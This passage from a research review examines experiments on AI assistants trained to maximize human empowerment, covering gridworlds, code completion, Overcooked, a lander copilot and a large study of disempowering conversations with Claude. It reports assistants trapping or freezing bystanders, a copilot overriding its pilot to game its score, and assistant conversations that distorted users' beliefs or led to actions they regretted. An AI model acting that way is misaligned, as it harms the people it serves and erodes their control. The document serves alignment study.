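| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% covers both objectives. An assistant trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. The 96% figure comes from the assistant that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

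The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only the boxes next to it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box. Greater capability didn't always increase harm. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistant had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often.

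The freezing result probably depends on how the researchers calculated the score. The score measures how much the user's next move affects where she will be three steps later, assuming that she is equally likely to make any move and that everyone then moves at random. This is neither channel capacity, which would use her best pattern of moves, nor effective empowerment, which would use her actual one. Because the calculation already includes random movement by the bystander, the assistant has little reason to stop the bystander. An assistant pursuing a particular goal may instead treat the bystander's movements as interference. A different assumption about bystanders could therefore have changed the 27% figure.

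In the layouts where the bystander lost most, one assistant that could push but not pull boxes pushed some toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stayed in it. An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, whereas an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed her.

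Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such harm occurs. Suppose an assistant takes four more actions that help the user at the bystander's expense than a random assistant would, and each takes at least half a bit from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives her back at most one bit, she ends up at least one bit worse off. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will take such actions.

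The layouts aren't typical situations, because the program that generates them places boxes around the user at the start. The rates also count any drop in the bystander's score, however small. In 44% to 73% of layouts, the assistant trained on empowerment left the bystander with at least as much measured control as a random assistant would have.

The experiment is also better evidence about the choice of objective than about optimization pressure. A more capable assistant had more actions to choose from, but the researchers didn't vary how long or how hard it searched for a high score. They measured the bystander's loss mainly with the same three-step score, but also recorded how often she reached her goals.

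Cannell's proposal to empower people more broadly leaves open how to combine their scores. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest way, adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. In 106 of their 110 layouts, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often. The measure of empowerment can't determine how much the user should give up, or therefore whether equal weights are right.

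### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tests a form of the idea on code completion, where an assistant suggests text and a programmer accepts or rejects it. The assistant was trained on solutions to 4,138 competition problems, written by a language model standing in for a human programmer. It learned to continue each solution from a random point and stop when the text was no longer predictable.

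The researchers first tested this on 554 programming problems, using a larger language model to simulate the programmer. They compared the trained assistant with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write completions of fixed or random length. The table shows how many problems the simulated programmer solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained on predictable text | Best alternative |
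|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came out ahead in every pairing, though one difference is within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary completions, but the largest such gain in the paper's tables is about that size. None of the comparisons includes a programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

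The simulations also contain a small case of Goodhart's law, because a developer who chose between two of the assistants by how often the programmer accepted their suggestions would have picked the worse one. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and solved 16% of the problems. With the assistant trained on predictable text, it accepted only 32% of suggestions but solved 28% of the problems.

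The researchers then ran a study with 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes working alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had learned to complete predictable text, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9). The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions wasn't statistically significant.

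People clearly liked this assistant better, but the study can't show how much of that was due to empowerment. They may have preferred its shorter and less frequent interruptions, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant trained to be brief in some other way. The study also didn't measure whether people understood their programs better or had more control over them.

Although the training needed no human feedback, the threshold for how predictable a completion had to be also depended partly on people's preferences. In the simulations, the assistant learned to stop before the estimated probability of the whole completion fell below about 80%. The user study used a threshold of about 6% because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

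The method optimizes the measure very little, because it sorts existing text and never searches for the situation in which a programmer's empowerment would be highest. Its results therefore show that a cautious use of the idea can help, which critics of maximizing empowerment can accept.

According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Song and colleagues found that language model agents with higher effective empowerment tend to do better at their tasks. This supports using effective empowerment to measure ability when nobody is optimizing it. But a proxy can correlate strongly with its target and still fail when agents are selected for scoring high on it.

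### Loss of control in real conversations

To find out whether an assistant's score still reflects a person's real control, researchers need a second measure that the assistant isn't trying to raise. *Who's in Charge?* offers one possibility that doesn't depend on counting the states a person could reach. It looks for three signs that a conversation may have weakened someone: she comes to believe something false, she adopts value judgments that aren't her own, or she acts against her values.

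The researchers applied this to 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

About 0.076% of conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message written by the AI and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

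These rates are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The study also found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, which would be especially hard to detect from a transcript.

Channel capacity would miss most of this. Someone who lets an AI write her comment on a plan to clear a forest can still write her own, so her options haven't shrunk, even if the AI's comment misstates her view. *Who's in Charge?* states that its definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. Conversely, a person locked in a room may see her situation clearly and act on her own values, and so count as empowered under that definition, while having almost no channel capacity. Researchers testing an assistant would need both kinds of measure.

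Asking people whether they are satisfied isn't a good substitute. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The main test of a language model trained to empower people was in software development, one of the areas where this kind of harm is least common. The training method may treat completing a predictable line of code the same way as completing a predictable message to an ex-partner, even though the risks differ.

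### Experiments before 2025

The older experiments used much weaker systems, so they no longer show what AI can do. They remain useful because they varied the estimate of empowerment, the weight placed on it and the time horizon, all of which designers still have to choose.

In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested effective empowerment in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant played with a program that had learned the game by imitation. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens. The third column of scores is for an assistant that used Du and colleagues' older substitute for empowerment, the variance of the states reached by random actions.

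| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance of states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Both empowerment methods were meant to give the partner more influence. One helped in every kitchen, but the other did worse than a random assistant, scoring 5.1 where random behavior earns 69.3. If its estimate of that influence had only been noisy, the assistant should have behaved more or less at random, so the low score suggests that it learned to get in the way.

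The same thing happened in grids where an assistant moves obstacles for a simulated person. With two obstacles, the methods did about equally well in the end. With more, the variance method did worse than a random assistant, while effective empowerment kept working. These results show that an assistant's estimate of empowerment can pass a simple test and fail a slightly harder one. They don't show whether people can use the control they get, because the simulated partners behaved in fixed ways.

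In one Overcooked run, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the partner's lead instead of finishing the dish that was closest to done. This is helpful if the partner had a reason to start a new pot, but otherwise it is slower than filling the other pot first.

Du and colleagues had tested the variance method in 2020, when it looked more promising. In their simplest experiment, an assistant could move four heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that calculated her empowerment directly got her to her goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. One that inferred her goal from two candidates also succeeded every time, in only 2.6 steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and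 to 50% when every square was a candidate. This assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. She then stood still beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal.

Using the variance instead of empowerment still worked in nearly every trial but took longer, averaging 6.7 steps when the person started in the middle of the grid. When the person started in a corner, the assistant failed 1% of the time because the variance is an inaccurate score and occasionally led it to block the goal too.

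The spacecraft-landing study used the same substitute for empowerment with 20 human players. A copilot could override a player's commands but couldn't see where the player was supposed to land. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained on landings alone, and 33% of the time with one that also received a bonus for the player's estimated empowerment. The second copilot kept the craft slower and steadier.

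The players' own ratings were less clear. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had enough control, they gave an average of 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the craft more stable but less responsive to left and right commands. A steadier craft is easier to land even if it responds less to its pilot, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that players had more control.

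Du and colleagues also tested weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the empowerment bonus with simulated pilots, and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. This is the clearest experimental case of an assistant raising its score at the expense of what a person wanted, though the paper doesn't report how often pilots landed at each weight.

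Cannell replies, in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, that the game is too short to count. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about long-term planning from the hovering. But if results from such a short game don't carry over to the real world, the rise from 17% to 33% isn't evidence for his view either.

In 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues directly tested how the horizon affects a helper that raises the range of choices of another agent, the "leader". The helper blocked the leader from a corridor when it looked one step ahead but gave later steps a high weight. With a long enough horizon and a high enough weight on the future, it moved out of the way. In a second grid, similar settings led it to hold down a switch that kept a door open for the leader.

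This supports Cannell's claim that some failures come from not looking far enough ahead. But when the same researchers tried Du and colleagues' method in the corridor, the helper stayed out of the way at a horizon of one step and blocked the leader at three and twelve. In the other grid, it opened the door at three steps but not at one or twelve. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this method mixed the helper's own options with the leader's. If a method measures the wrong thing, a longer horizon may not fix the problem.

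Experiments also provide some of the best evidence for using choice as a proxy for reward. In a game where two agents have to cooperate to pick apples, researchers trained a helper to increase how much choice the leader had. The leader's choice score and reward rose together during training, and the leader eventually did about as well as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on choice protected a leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because the choice score gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the reward changed only when something went wrong.

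So a proxy can be easier to learn from than the goal it stands for, and optimizing it can then produce a better result. However, the score in both games was only the randomness of the leader's next action. As in the scrambled panel example, someone's actions can also be random because they have no idea what to do. Here the leader had already learned to play and its behavior no longer changed, so its randomness probably reflected having several good moves. A helper that could confuse the leader might have scored well by doing so.

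### Agents that maximize the measure for themselves

Cannell also relies on experiments in which agents increase their own empowerment. These agents have moved to the middle of rooms, used keys, escaped predators and learned to run and hop, without any reward for doing so. He argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that such evidence shows plans converging quickly on empowerment. The experiments show that the measure can produce sensible behavior. But an assistant may not notice when the person it is helping can't use an option, while an agent pursuing its own empowerment finds this out by trying.

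Work on skill discovery, in which robots teach themselves skills by maximizing mutual information, has had more mixed results. Suppose a robot in a grid of 100 cells has four skills. If each skill reliably takes it to a different cell, the mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the highest possible score for four skills. The robot can get this score by visiting four neighboring cells and never visiting the other 96.

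This is why simulated robots trained this way have often learned skills that barely move them. Park and colleagues responded by rewarding skills for how much they change the state, and later by rewarding hard-to-achieve changes more. Other researchers have rewarded agents for visiting a wide range of states and given them many more skills to choose from.

These changes produce more varied behavior, but they do it by adding an assumption about which differences are important. Measuring differences by distance is reasonable for a robot learning to walk, but it would lead an assistant to favor moving a person's furniture across the room over correcting one digit in her bank details.

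### Raising the pressure step by step

Researchers can look more directly for Goodhart's law in the reward models used to train language models. They optimize the reward model's score increasingly hard while tracking quality with a separate measure that the optimizer doesn't use. If quality rises and then falls, they can see roughly where the score stopped being useful.

None of the experiments described here shows whether outcomes get worse as an assistant searches harder for ways to increase empowerment. Du and colleagues varied the weight on their empowerment score over a millionfold range but didn't publish the success rate at each weight. Franzmeyer and colleagues tracked the leader's reward throughout training and saw no decline, but their leader couldn't become confused about its controls. Yang and colleagues gave their assistants more power, which isn't the same as making them search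 harder.

The experiments also couldn't test the critics' main example, in which an assistant replaces a small set of controls that people understand with a larger set that they don't. Most of these assistants could move boxes, carry ingredients or suggest text, but they couldn't change what a person's own actions did. The lander copilot could, because it stood between the player and the thrusters, and its players reported losing some sideways control.

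A direct test could use something like the panel of ten switches. An assistant would design control panels for volunteers, comparing four designs, then a hundred, then ten thousand. Researchers would tell each volunteer which outcome to produce and count how often she succeeded. If measured control kept rising while the volunteers' success rate fell, the critics would be right about channel capacity. If both kept rising, the defenders would have evidence they now lack. The same test could compare channel capacity with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which should do better only if the assistant correctly judges what each volunteer understands.
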